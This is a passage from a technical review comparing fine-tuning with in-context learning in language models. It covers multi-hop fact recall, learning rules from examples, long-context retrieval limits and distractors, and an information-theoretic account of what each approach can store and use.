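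The order of the layers explains why. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge at about layer 5. The upper layers must then look up the second fact, but they never learned to do that for facts that appeared in training only on their own.

Zhang and colleagues fixed this by running the input through the same four layers twice, so that the layers that store the second fact are used again. The model then correctly answered the questions it had failed before, with no additional two-hop practice. Self-patching from a late layer into a middle one has a similar effect, because the vector passes through some of the layers again. So the need for exposure that Karmim and colleagues found may be a limit of standard transformers with standard training,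 and Shi's results suggest that a pretrained model may need only a better representation of the new fact.

### Latent learning and episodic memory

*Latent learning*, by Lampinen and colleagues, attributes the failure to what the training task rewards. The term comes from experiments in the 1920s, in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze. When the rats later became hungry, they rushed to food they had previously ignored, so they had learned where it was before they had any use for it. Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks mostly fail to learn this way. Training stores information in a form that suits the current task, and the network uses that information later only if the new task gives it a direct or associative cue. The failure to reverse a memorised fact is one example. In the embryo case, training rewards the model for giving IGFBP3 as an answer,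 but never for using IGFBP3 to find a drug.

They illustrate the idea with 4,096 invented codes, each of which replaces 40 symbols with others. They trained a small transformer on definitions of the codes and on messages encoded with them. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in the messages. The model could reproduce these definitions, and it could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in its prompt, but without the definition there it almost always failed.

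Lampinen and colleagues then gave another model a substitute for episodic memory (memory of particular experiences). For each task, they put at least one relevant training document in the prompt, mixed with irrelevant ones. This model encoded the missing symbols very well. It had, in effect, retrieval-augmented generation with a perfect search, so it could reread the definition and use it in a way its earlier training hadn't covered.

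The model also needed training in using its context. When none of the training documents contained both a definition and a message, retrieval raised accuracy on the missing symbols to only about 6%.

Multi-hop questions are also harder for a real search than for a perfect one. The embryo question doesn't contain the word "IGFBP3", so a search for similar text may find the fact about embryos and miss the one about Mecasermin. The model, or the search program, may have to find the first fact and use it to search for the second.

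### Which known facts support new ones

The facts a model already knows also differ in how well it can build on them. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models already knew and gave the answers arbitrary labels. For example, models know that Paris is in Europe, and "crab" might stand for Europe. They fine-tuned a model to say that the emblem of Paris in a certain novel shows a crab, along with similar facts about other places, but never mentioned continents. Then they asked for the emblem of Munich. A model that uses what it knows about continents should also say "crab".

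Before the fine-tuning, they measured how easily a simple linear classifier could predict "Europe" from the model's vector for "Paris", which they call pre-linearity. Across 70 relations, pre-linearity correlated strongly with the share of held-out questions that the fine-tuned model got right. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights. How accurately the model could recall the original relation was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74.

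Mehri and Schütze also checked whether simpler differences between relations could explain the result. When they held constant recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and the frequency of the names in pretraining text, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. The classifier also helped to predict mistakes. If it wrongly placed Munich in Asia, the fine-tuned model was more likely to answer with Asia's animal. But they only observed differences in linearity and didn't change it, so some other property of the relations could produce both the linearity and the generalisation.

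They distinguish their question from multi-hop inference, because the emblem of Munich doesn't follow logically from the training facts. But one can think of Europe as a bridge between Munich and the crab. If Munich's vector already contains "Europe" in a simple form, fine-tuning may be able to attach "crab" to it directly. This would fit Shi's finding that the form of the bridge matters, and Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models could answer questions about a person when a classifier could extract the facts from the person's name.

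Latent learning is compatible with all of these accounts, since it describes why training leaves a fact in an unhelpful form and the others describe that form. The clearest conflict is between Dai and colleagues, who take the late-layer vector as a good model for the middle layers, and Shi, who finds that it is the wrong target. Testing both methods on chains of two new facts, with settings tuned for each method, would help decide between them.

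### Reasoning before the answer

A model can also write down the bridge before it answers. Once it has written "IGFBP3", the name is in the context window, and the model can process it from the first layer like any other word. The second step is then an ordinary question about a single fact. Writing down the bridge should therefore help under every explanation above.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that, after fine-tuning on invented facts from separate documents, all the models tested answered two-hop questions with high accuracy when they reasoned step by step. Without these steps, they performed at chance, even though their training had included other two-hop questions with direct answers.

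Dai and colleagues found a smaller benefit in 2026. Instructing their fine-tuned models to reason in two steps raised chaining accuracy on the biomedical facts from 7.8% to 13.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 11.4% to 28.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 12.4% to 39.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. The 7B model could recall 99.6% of the facts, so reasoning closed only about 30% of the gap between its chaining accuracy and its recall.

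Part of the remaining gap may come from how the test was scored. It counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't put the label "Answer:" before it, and 50 epochs of training on short answers may have made the models worse at following such instructions. Reasoning also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on intersection questions from 77.4% to 39.8%, which suggests a problem other than missing knowledge.

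Newer models are trained to reason and may use reasoning better than older ones. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. The questions were about facts from pretraining, and most needed only one fact. Reasoning still helped all three models, and with repeated attempts it produced correct answers that they almost never gave without it. It helped no more on questions labelled as complex, but there were fewer than about 100 multi-step questions, too few to rule out a difference. Reasoning therefore seems to improve recall itself, as well as letting a model work through a question in steps.

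Some of this improvement comes from more computation. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The rest comes from related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. Gemini gave the wrong name at first when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly after listing the earlier kings. Putting such a list in the prompt also worked with reasoning switched off.

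But the recalled facts can be wrong, and a mistake in the bridge usually makes the final answer wrong too. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the recalled facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, it was 71.1% compared with 32.2%. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of the difference, but a difference remained between attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts whose stated facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second.

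## Learning a rule or task from examples

To sort film reviews into positive and negative ones, a model has to learn a rule, or mapping, that gives the right output for any input, including reviews it has never seen. This differs from remembering a fact, such as who directed a film. The model can learn the rule from examples in its prompt or by being fine-tuned on them. On the derivatoids, learning from the prompt generally worked better with few examples, but only fine-tuning kept improving as the number of examples grew.

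Fine-tuning did badly on facts mostly when a question required something the model hadn't practised in training, such as naming the director when given the film. A test of a rule usually has the same form as the training. For example, the model learns by labelling reviews and is then tested on labelling new ones. Fine-tuning therefore loses its main disadvantage, and with enough examples it often does better than learning from context.

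### An early disagreement

The first comparisons disagreed, partly because researchers compared different models. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned T0, a model with 11 billion weights, on 20 to 70 examples of each of nine language tasks. It scored 72.4%, while GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and the examples in its prompt, scored 66.6%. But T0 had already been trained on many other tasks and scored 66.9% with no examples, so fine-tuning added only about five and a half points, and the rest of its score came from the choice of model.

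In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) studied more than 350 models. They adapted most of them to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on 15 other datasets, including questions about Amazon reviews and film plots. Models with examples in the prompt lost less accuracy on the new datasets than fully fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. But the best fine-tuned model did about as well on the new datasets as the best prompted one, and scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD.

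Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on the same models with the same number of examples. They used seven sizes of OPT, an open model family, from 125 million to 30 billion weights. In one task, the models learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using 16 examples from either the RTE or the MNLI dataset. They were then tested on HANS, a dataset designed to detect models that judge by shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other.

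On ordinary test questions the two routes scored about the same. On HANS, fine-tuning had these leads over prompting for models of the same size:

| Model size | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 12 points | 9 points |
| 13 billion | 11 points | 8 points |
| 30 billion | −2 points | 0 points |

Most of the prompted models had hardly learned the task, so fine-tuning's lead at the middle sizes partly reflects how weak OPT was at in-context learning. The lead disappeared at 30 billion weights. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does better at this size too, but that seems to depend on using HANS scores to choose among versions of the model saved during training. Their experiment does refute the claim that fine-tuned models are bound to generalise worse to unfamiliar test questions.

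### Three conditions for a fair comparison

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, blame the mixed results on poorly controlled experiments. They set three conditions:

- The task must have exact boundaries. It should need no instructions, which models may interpret differently, and no model should have met it in pretraining.
- Both routes must get the same training and test examples, and each must run at its own best setting.
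- The score must mean the same thing for both routes.

In their view, Mosbach and colleagues only partly met the conditions on the task and the resources, and failed the one on the score.

To meet all three, Ghosh and colleagues had models learn invented languages. Each language comes from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols until only ordinary tokens are left. These are some of the rules for one language, whose tokens are the digits 1 to 9. Each symbol has two possible replacements, and each has a probability of one half:

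| Symbol | Replacements |
|---|---|
| A13 | A10 A12 A11, or A12 A11 A10 |
| A12 | 9 8 7, or 8 7 |
| A11 | 6 5, or 6 4 5 |
| A10 | 3 1, or 1 2 3 |

For example, A13 can become A10 A12 A11, and these can become 3 1, 8 7 and 6 5, which gives 318765. This takes four choices, so the probability of getting this string is $(1/2)^4$, or one in 16. Two more levels of rules join blocks like this into strings of 30 to 72 digits.

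They gave between 1 and 1,024 strings to 18 open models from six families (Mistral, Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia and OPT), each with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. For fine-tuning, they trained all the weights for 50 epochs and used the best epoch. For in-context learning, they put the strings one after another in the prompt, up to the limit of each model's context window, and also tried repeating them up to 16 times.

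### The discriminative test

A low loss on new strings from the language doesn't necessarily show that a model has learned the grammar. As the models saw more examples, their loss also fell on strings that broke the grammar slightly. Losses from fine-tuning and in-context learning also can't be compared on the same scale, because fine-tuning changes the weights, while in-context learning changes the text before the string.

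Ghosh and colleagues therefore check whether a model finds valid strings more probable than invalid ones. In the strictest version, they make each invalid string by adding, deleting or replacing one token in a valid one. Changing 318765 to 318775 is enough, since no choice of rules for A13 produces it. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random valid string $s$ has a lower loss than a random invalid string $s'$:

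$$\text{AUC}=P\big(\text{loss}(s)<\text{loss}(s')\big)$$

Suppose three valid strings have losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and three invalid ones have losses of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2. The valid string has the lower loss in eight of the nine possible valid-invalid pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A model that had learned nothing about the grammar would get about 0.5. If an unfamiliar prompt added 0.5 to all six losses, the AUC would still be 0.89, so the score can be compared between routes and between models. Like log-probability scoring of multiple-choice questions, it measures only how a model ranks the options, not what it would write.

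### Fine-tuning wins on the language it was taught

With enough strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model reached an AUC above 0.99, and size made little difference. In-context learning varied much more, even when Ghosh and colleagues limited the comparison to 32 strings so that they would fit in every model's context window. The Qwen and Mistral families averaged 0.78 and Llama-2 0.77, but Pythia scored only 0.61 and Llama-3 only 0.59. Newer or larger models sometimes did worse than related models that were older or smaller. Repeating the strings in the prompt lowered the scores.

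Fine-tuning usually did better than in-context learning when models of about seven billion weights received equal numbers of strings, and its lead grew with the number of strings. In-context learning came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

The study also compared the models' loss on each string when they learned from context and when they were fine-tuned. The two losses were positively correlated, with a coefficient below 0.8, and the correlation tended to fall as the models saw more strings. This suggests that models learn similar patterns by both methods at first, and that the patterns differ more as the models learn the language better.

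The choice of tokens affected in-context learning far more than fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues wrote the same grammar in digits, in letters and in tokens that barely occur in pretraining text. When learning from its prompt, Qwen-2.5-7B did worst with the rare tokens, while fine-tuning worked with all three. This may be because fine-tuning can change how the model represents a rare token, whereas a prompted model must use the poor representation it already has. Nonsense words also seemed to make long prompts harder for Gemini to use.

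### What the tie outside the training language means

To test generalisation beyond the training distribution, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar. One change makes A10 produce 1 3 2 instead of 1 2 3. They taught the models the original language and tested them on the altered ones. In-context learning and fine-tuning scored about equally, and both did well only on the language with a single change.

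This tie is less informative than it sounds, because nothing in the training strings hints that 1 3 2 will become valid, and a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly would treat it as a mistake. HANS, by contrast, keeps the rule the same and only makes the sentences trickier. When Ghosh and colleagues tested models on MNLI, using different genres for training and testing, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on the unfamiliar genres too. They distrust that result because the models may have seen MNLI in pretraining and the genres may not differ much. But it agrees with Mosbach and colleagues' findings, and a change of genre is closer to what most users would mean by a new situation.

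The models were also fairly old and had no instruction training. They had to score each string directly, without first studying the examples and writing down the rules. A current reasoning model might learn much more from the same 32 strings.

### Working out what the examples have in common

So far the models only had to continue the task in the examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a fine-tuned model can also state the hidden fact underlying its examples. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, in which a model infers a fact from many training documents and uses it later without any of those documents in its prompt. They were concerned that a developer might remove dangerous information from the training text but leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it.

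In their best-known experiment, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337". No single document identifies the place as Paris, but several distances together do, because each one puts it on a circle around a known city. They left out all known cities within 2,000 km so that the model couldn't just name a close neighbour. Each run covered five hidden cities, with about 5,000 examples for each.

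When asked which city the number stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also use the hidden city's identity to pick its typical food from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, giving the right one an average probability of 57%.

The experiment was one of five:

| Task | A training example | What the model has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | City 50337 is Paris |
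| Coins | A certain coin landed heads | The coin lands heads 70% of the time |
| Functions | A function turns 19 into 6 | It divides by three and rounds down |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs, each with an output one lower | One of two hidden functions subtracts 1 |
| Parity | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | X1 is 1, and X2 and X3 are 0 |

GPT-3.5 beat guessing on all five tasks, but often not by much. It wrote correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions but struggled with those combining multiplication and addition. On the mixture of functions, where the hidden functions had no names, its answers were poor in absolute terms. With the coins, it rarely stated the bias accurately, although models trained on a coin with a bias of 0.8 gave that value a higher probability than models trained on one with a bias of 0.7. Fine-tuned GPT-4 did better on the four tasks where Treutlein and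 colleagues tested it.

The models could also find a function's input from its output, although they had trained only in the forward direction. This is consistent with the reversal curse. A model that has worked out that a function adds 14 can subtract 14 using arithmetic it already knows, but it can't use general knowledge to work out who directed an invented film.

The success is also consistent with the failures on single facts. Representing City 50337 as Paris lowers a model's loss on thousands of training examples at once, so training strongly favours that representation. Representing the reverse of the Barrington sentence would not lower the loss on any training example.

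### The same examples in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with the training documents in its prompt. It did worse than the fine-tuned model on all five tasks and essentially failed on locations, coins and parity.

The experiment is good evidence that training can extract a hidden rule from scattered examples, but only weak evidence that prompting can't. The prompt held at most 200 relevant examples, while fine-tuning used up to 32,000. Going from 10 examples to 200 barely helped, so Treutlein and colleagues doubt that the shortage explains why in-context learning failed. It may matter more that the model wasn't allowed to reason before answering. Estimating a coin's bias from 200 flips is easy for a model that can write down a count, but hard for one that has to answer at once. Treutlein and colleagues also chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do, did not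 try to improve the prompts, and saw better in-context results from GPT-4 in preliminary tests.

Fine-tuning a model on one rule doesn't seem to make it better at finding others. In *MatheMagic* (2025), a test built on altered rules of arithmetic, fine-tuning on one altered rule lowered the scores on all the others. Models that had to infer the rules from examples in the prompt often failed as well.

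### Training on the rule itself

Often the developer already knows the rule and could put it in the training text instead of examples. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) did this with short Python functions under made-up names. Suppose a function called Zibble doubles a number and subtracts 3. The model trains on the code and must then work out Zibble of 10, which is 17, without seeing the code again.

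Training on the code alone hardly worked, since predicting the text of a program gives a model no practice at running it. Cook and colleagues supplied the practice with other functions, in either of two orders:

- In the *proactive* curriculum, the model first trains on 100 functions together with worked examples of running them. It then trains on the code of 100 new functions, with no worked examples.
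- In the *retroactive* curriculum, the model first trains on the code of all the functions. It then trains on worked examples for only some of them.

After the proactive curriculum, Qwen3-14B gave the right output for the new functions 37% of the time when it could reason before answering. It had scored zero before training, and it scored at or near zero after either stage alone. The retroactive curriculum also worked, especially when the second stage used reinforcement learning. When fine-tuned on the worked examples, the model tended to memorise them before it improved on other functions.

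Practice on some functions thus carried over to others. In contrast, the combined biographies that Karmim and colleagues gave to small GPT-2 models helped only with the people they described. A pretrained model of this size can already run code that it sees in a prompt, so practice may only need to teach it to do the same with code it remembers.

For a new function, training on its code once per epoch worked about as well as training on up to 100 worked examples of it. The comparison is fair because the models that learned from worked examples had also been through the first stage. But that stage used 3,000 worked examples, 30 for each of its 100 functions, so the method reduces the total number of examples only if someone then teaches the model many new rules. Python code worked better than an English description, and the prompts around the code needed varied wording.

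A stated rule also covers cases that the examples miss. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o new ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When the examples mostly used a few popular shifts, such as 13 places, the model did worse on other shifts. Training on program code for the ciphers made the model more consistent across shifts, and combining the code with the skewed examples gave the best results.

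Even so, models ran a function more reliably with its code in the prompt than after training on that code. If the rule is known and short enough to state, putting it in the prompt is still better than fine-tuning on it.

### How many examples it takes

The case for fine-tuning is stronger when a rule is hard to state but examples of it are plentiful. The number of examples needed varies by task. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) found that small fine-tuned models needed about 100 labelled examples on average to match larger general models that had not been fine-tuned. Allowing for variation between training runs raised that number by 100% to 200%, and tasks with only two possible labels needed considerably more. Because the two methods were tested on different models, the result is more useful for choosing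 between these options in practice than for comparing the methods themselves.

Even a model fine-tuned on thousands of examples can do worse than one given at most a few in its prompt when it has to write a different kind of text from what it trained on. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of a task and compared it with the original model, which had at most seven examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned model usually did better on text similar to its training data. On unfamiliar text, it still matched or beat the original at classification, but it was worse at writing summaries and questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a classifier can reuse the same few labels on any text, whereas a good summary of a research paper's reviews may be very different from the news summaries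 the model trained on.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, prove for the average case that if all the examples fit in the prompt, fine-tuning on them can add only what the model fails to use there. On the invented grammars, models often failed to use a great deal of what was in the prompt.

Fine-tuning and prompting with examples can also be combined. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and Li (2025) fine-tuned models on a task with worked examples in each training prompt, then included such examples again when using the models. This consistently matched, and often clearly beat, both ordinary fine-tuning and prompting alone. Yang and colleagues likewise found that putting examples in the training prompts helped their model generalise on writing tasks. This kind of training gives the model practice at using its prompt, whereas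 Soudani and colleagues trained on questions and answers alone, which did not.

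## How much information each way can hold and use

A prompt can't be longer than the model's context window. GPT-6 Astra's window of 1,050,000 tokens can hold several novels, but not all the files of a large company. Fine-tuning accepts any amount of text, because the training program works through it piece by piece, but a fixed number of weights can store only a limited amount of information. Models often fail to use information they have, so they usually run into difficulty well before either limit.

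### Longer prompts

In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on prompts of 8,000 to a million tokens. In their retrieval test, the model has to tell apart eight related items hidden in a long text. GPT-5.2 averaged 88.2 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0 over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, but their averages over lengths up to a million were 47.3 and 49.7. When a text was too long for a model's context window, the researchers cut out the middle, so missing text may explain some of the losses.

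The same two models averaged about 98 when classifying an item after reading a long list of labelled examples, over lengths up to a million tokens. A likely reason is that a model that overlooks one example can still rely on others of the same class, whereas a retrieval question may depend on a single passage.

Retrieval is also improving quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a version of the same test with 512,000 to a million tokens, while its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%.

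Models also get worse at answering ordinary questions about documents as the prompt grows. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and finds a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Most of the models also made up more answers about things that weren't in the documents. Llama 3.3 70B's fabrication rate rose from 42% to 54%. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable with longer inputs even on simple tasks. They work for Chroma, which sells search software for RAG and so has an interest in the result.

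*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as the input grew, even when the evidence came right before the question, where the model could easily find it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 generally held up better than smaller open models.

### Distractors and scattered evidence

A passage about the right subject that doesn't contain the answer distracts a model more than an unrelated passage does. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured this effect in *The First Drop of Ink*. They gave three open models a passage with the answer and filled the rest of a 128,000-token prompt with other passages. They varied the share of these that were hard distractors, which a search program had picked for their similarity to the question.

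Accuracy fell steeply with the first few distractors and then levelled off. For Qwen2.5-7B, on one set of questions, the first 10% of hard distractors accounted for 58% of the total drop in accuracy. If every distractor had lowered accuracy equally, they would have accounted for 10%.

Gao and colleagues explain this with the softmax function that divides up a model's attention. Suppose, for simplicity, that each passage gets a single attention score: 9 for the right passage, 8 for a hard distractor and 1 for an easy one. Softmax gives each passage a share proportional to $e$ raised to its score. If there are 100 distractors and 10 of them are hard, the right passage gets

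$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+10e^{8}+90e^{1}}\approx 21\%$$

of the attention. With no hard distractors it would get 97%, and with 100 it would get 3%. The first ten therefore do most of the damage.

By the same reasoning, removing half of the hard distractors helps very little. When Gao and colleagues filtered the passages, most of the improvement came from shortening the prompt. Removing hard distractors helped substantially only when almost none remained. Retrieving extra passages to be safe can therefore make a RAG system perform worse than retrieving a few good ones.

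Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reports this effect in a version of Qwen2.5-7B with a million-token window, but finds it weaker on easier tasks. More distractors lowered that model's accuracy even when the prompt length stayed the same.

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, studied what makes it hard to answer questions about naturally occurring texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models on 6,550 questions. For each question they measured scope, the share of the text that serves as evidence, and dispersion, the fraction of the non-evidence text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. If a 100,000-token report has two relevant passages of 500 tokens each, with 49,500 tokens between them,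 the scope is 1% and the dispersion is 0.5.

Qin and colleagues compared the 25th and 75th percentiles within each task and found that greater scope went with a loss of 2.1 points, greater length with 1.7, more reasoning steps with 1.6 and greater dispersion with 1.1. Greater length went with a loss of 2.0 points when the evidence was widely spread and 1.1 points when it was close together. They call the first decline sharp, but it is less than one point larger than the second, which is hardly dramatic. These results are only correlations, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash greater scope went with slightly higher scores.

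*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) covers nine model configurations, including versions of GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. Several did quite well on the easier tasks, even with prompts of 128,000 tokens, but performance collapsed for all of them as the tasks got harder. A long prompt is therefore fairly safe when a recent model only has to look up one fact, but riskier when the answer depends on many parts of the text.

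A fine-tuned model can answer from a short prompt, so it avoids these problems. But it has to retrieve the information from its weights, which often fails when the question differs from the training text.

### Hundreds or thousands of examples

With larger context windows, a prompt can hold hundreds or thousands of worked examples, an approach known as many-shot in-context learning. Bornschein and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of it, by Agarwal and colleagues and by Bertsch and colleagues. Later tests on small open models suggest that adding examples eventually stops helping. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored 76% on the OpenBookQA question set with 256 examples but 73% with 512. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a different task peaked at 78% with 256 examples, then gradually declined.

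*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) compares in-context examples with fine-tuning. Three examples in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. But accuracy dropped sharply once the prompt contained more than 900 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving as its training set grew. A model with 14 billion weights did consistently better than one with seven billion. The drop in accuracy may have more to do with small models than with many-shot learning in general, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified almost perfectly from very long lists in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

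On the invented languages of Ghosh and colleagues, too, prompted models failed to use much of what was in the prompt. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) shows how large this failure can be. It compares language models with a random forest, a conventional program that learns a set of decision trees from the examples. These are the scores on a classification dataset called sylvine:

| Examples | Qwen, in context | Model with extra pretraining for many-shot learning, in context | Random forest |
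|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.607 | 0.557 | 0.599 |
| 64 | 0.610 | 0.808 | 0.882 |
| 512 | 0.599 | 0.840 | 0.907 |

Qwen learned nothing from 512 examples, although the random forest learned a great deal from the same ones. Extra pretraining closed most of the gap, so the ability to learn from a long list of examples depends partly on training. That ability remained unreliable, though. On another dataset, the score of the model with extra pretraining fell from 0.963 with 256 examples to 0.822 with 512.

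The effect of training a model with examples in the prompt also depends on which examples the trainer chooses. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested this on four open models, with tasks such as translation and writing database queries. Models trained with random examples gained little from closely related ones later. Models trained with similar examples did worse when no close match was available, and were more likely to copy an answer from the prompt. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples during training avoided both problems.

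### Counting the gain in bits

Chlon and Huang measure both routes on one scale. The cost of an answer is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so a right answer with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits and one with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit. The gain from new information is the number of bits it saves. They prove that, on average,

$$\text{gain}=\text{information stored about the query}+\text{correction of the prior}-\text{decoding loss}$$

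The same equation applies to a prompted model, which stores the information in its key-value cache, and to a fine-tuned one, which stores it in its weights. The first term is what an ideal reader could learn about the answer from the cache or weights. The second is the benefit of learning which answers are common, without learning anything about this particular question. Chlon and Huang use the second term to explain why worked examples can help even when their labels are random, since the examples still show the format and the possible labels. The decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of an ideal reader's.

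Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, and the base model gives each a probability of 1/8 and the remaining 1/2 to answers that are never right. Its loss on the right answer is 3 bits. Learning only which four answers are possible would raise each probability to 1/4 and lower the loss to 2 bits, so correcting the prior reduces the loss by 1 bit.

Suppose a document in the prompt identifies which of four equally likely answers is right. The context then holds the 2 bits needed to pick the answer. If the model gives the right answer a probability of only 1/2, its log loss is 1 bit, whereas an ideal reader would be certain and have no loss. A fine-tuned model might instead store only 1 bit, enough to rule out two answers, and give each of the other two a probability of 1/2. Its loss is also 1 bit, even though it makes full use of what it has stored.

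| | Information stored | Correction of the prior | Decoding loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In context | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Fine-tuned | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Better fine-tuning could store both bits and gain 3, 1 more than context, because the prompted model failed to use one bit. In general, if all the material fits in the window, fine-tuning can beat context by at most context's decoding loss. So when fine-tuning wins under these conditions, the prompted model must be failing to use some of the information in its prompt, as Qwen did with sylvine.

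"Stored" here means only that an ideal reader could in principle recover the text from the weights. Chlon and Huang point out that this is generally true after ordinary high-precision fine-tuning, because different training texts leave different weights. A model that has trained on the Barrington sentence but can't name the film's director may well have stored the fact, and its failure counts as decoding loss. The equation therefore doesn't predict which route will do better on a reversed or two-hop question until someone measures how much each model loses.

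A learner that needs fewer bits also doesn't always get more answers right. In one of their tests on tables of data, an in-context learner needed fewer bits than a conventional program because its probabilities were better, but it chose the right label slightly less often.

### When the material outgrows the window

Fine-tuning becomes more useful when the material no longer fits in the context window. Chlon and Huang trained a transformer with 104,194 weights to learn numerical relationships from examples, and limited its window to 8 or 16 examples. When all the examples fitted, context beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the model worse. With more examples than the window could hold, context stopped improving, while the gain from fine-tuning rose to 10.7 of a possible 11.5 bits at 1,024 examples. Fine-tuning overtook context at 128 examples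 with the 8-example window and at 256 with the 16-example window, in both cases 16 times what the window could hold.

The weights also have a limit, because a fine-tune can't store more bits than the numbers it changes contain. A rank-4 LoRA update to one GPT-3 matrix has 98,304 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can hold at most about 200 kilobytes. Full fine-tuning has far more room, but the same weights must also hold what the model learned in pretraining.

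### The GPT-2 results

Chlon and Huang's comparison of the two routes on language uses GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights and a window of 1,024 tokens. In one task, the model received passages of Shakespeare and had to predict other passages. In the other, it saw the first 8 tokens of an excerpt from a passage it had received and had to produce the next 24. These are the costs in bits per token, where lower is better:

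| Task | Material | In context | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Shakespeare | 4 passages of 64 tokens | 6.98–7.23 | 6.59–6.68 |
| Predicting Shakespeare | 256 passages of 64 tokens | 6.80–7.13 | 5.68–5.70 |
| Recall, 1 epoch | 512 tokens | 0.62–1.92 | 5.44–6.64 |
| Recall, 4 epochs | 512 tokens | 0.62–1.92 | 2.91–4.46 |
| Recall, 16 epochs | 512 tokens | 0.62–1.92 | 0.23–0.36 |
| Recall, 1 epoch | 4,096 tokens | 5.16–5.52 | 4.70–5.32 |
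| Recall, 16 epochs | 4,096 tokens | 5.16–5.52 | 0.30–0.39 |

GPT-2 predicted new passages of Shakespeare better after fine-tuning on four passages than with those four in its prompt, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. The four passages fit easily in its context window, so GPT-2 must miss at least that much of the possible improvement when it reads them in context. They could teach it little about the new passages except what Shakespeare's text is generally like, and it learned less of that from the prompt than from fine-tuning.

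The model recalled the short passage much better from context than after one or four epochs of fine-tuning, but 16 epochs were enough to memorise it. The long passage didn't fit, so the prompt included only its last 960 tokens.

Chlon and Huang measured the loss more directly in a small test. They gave GPT-2 a list of four facts, each with eight possible answers, for a total of 12 bits of information. Its answers carried only 5.14 of those bits, or 43%.

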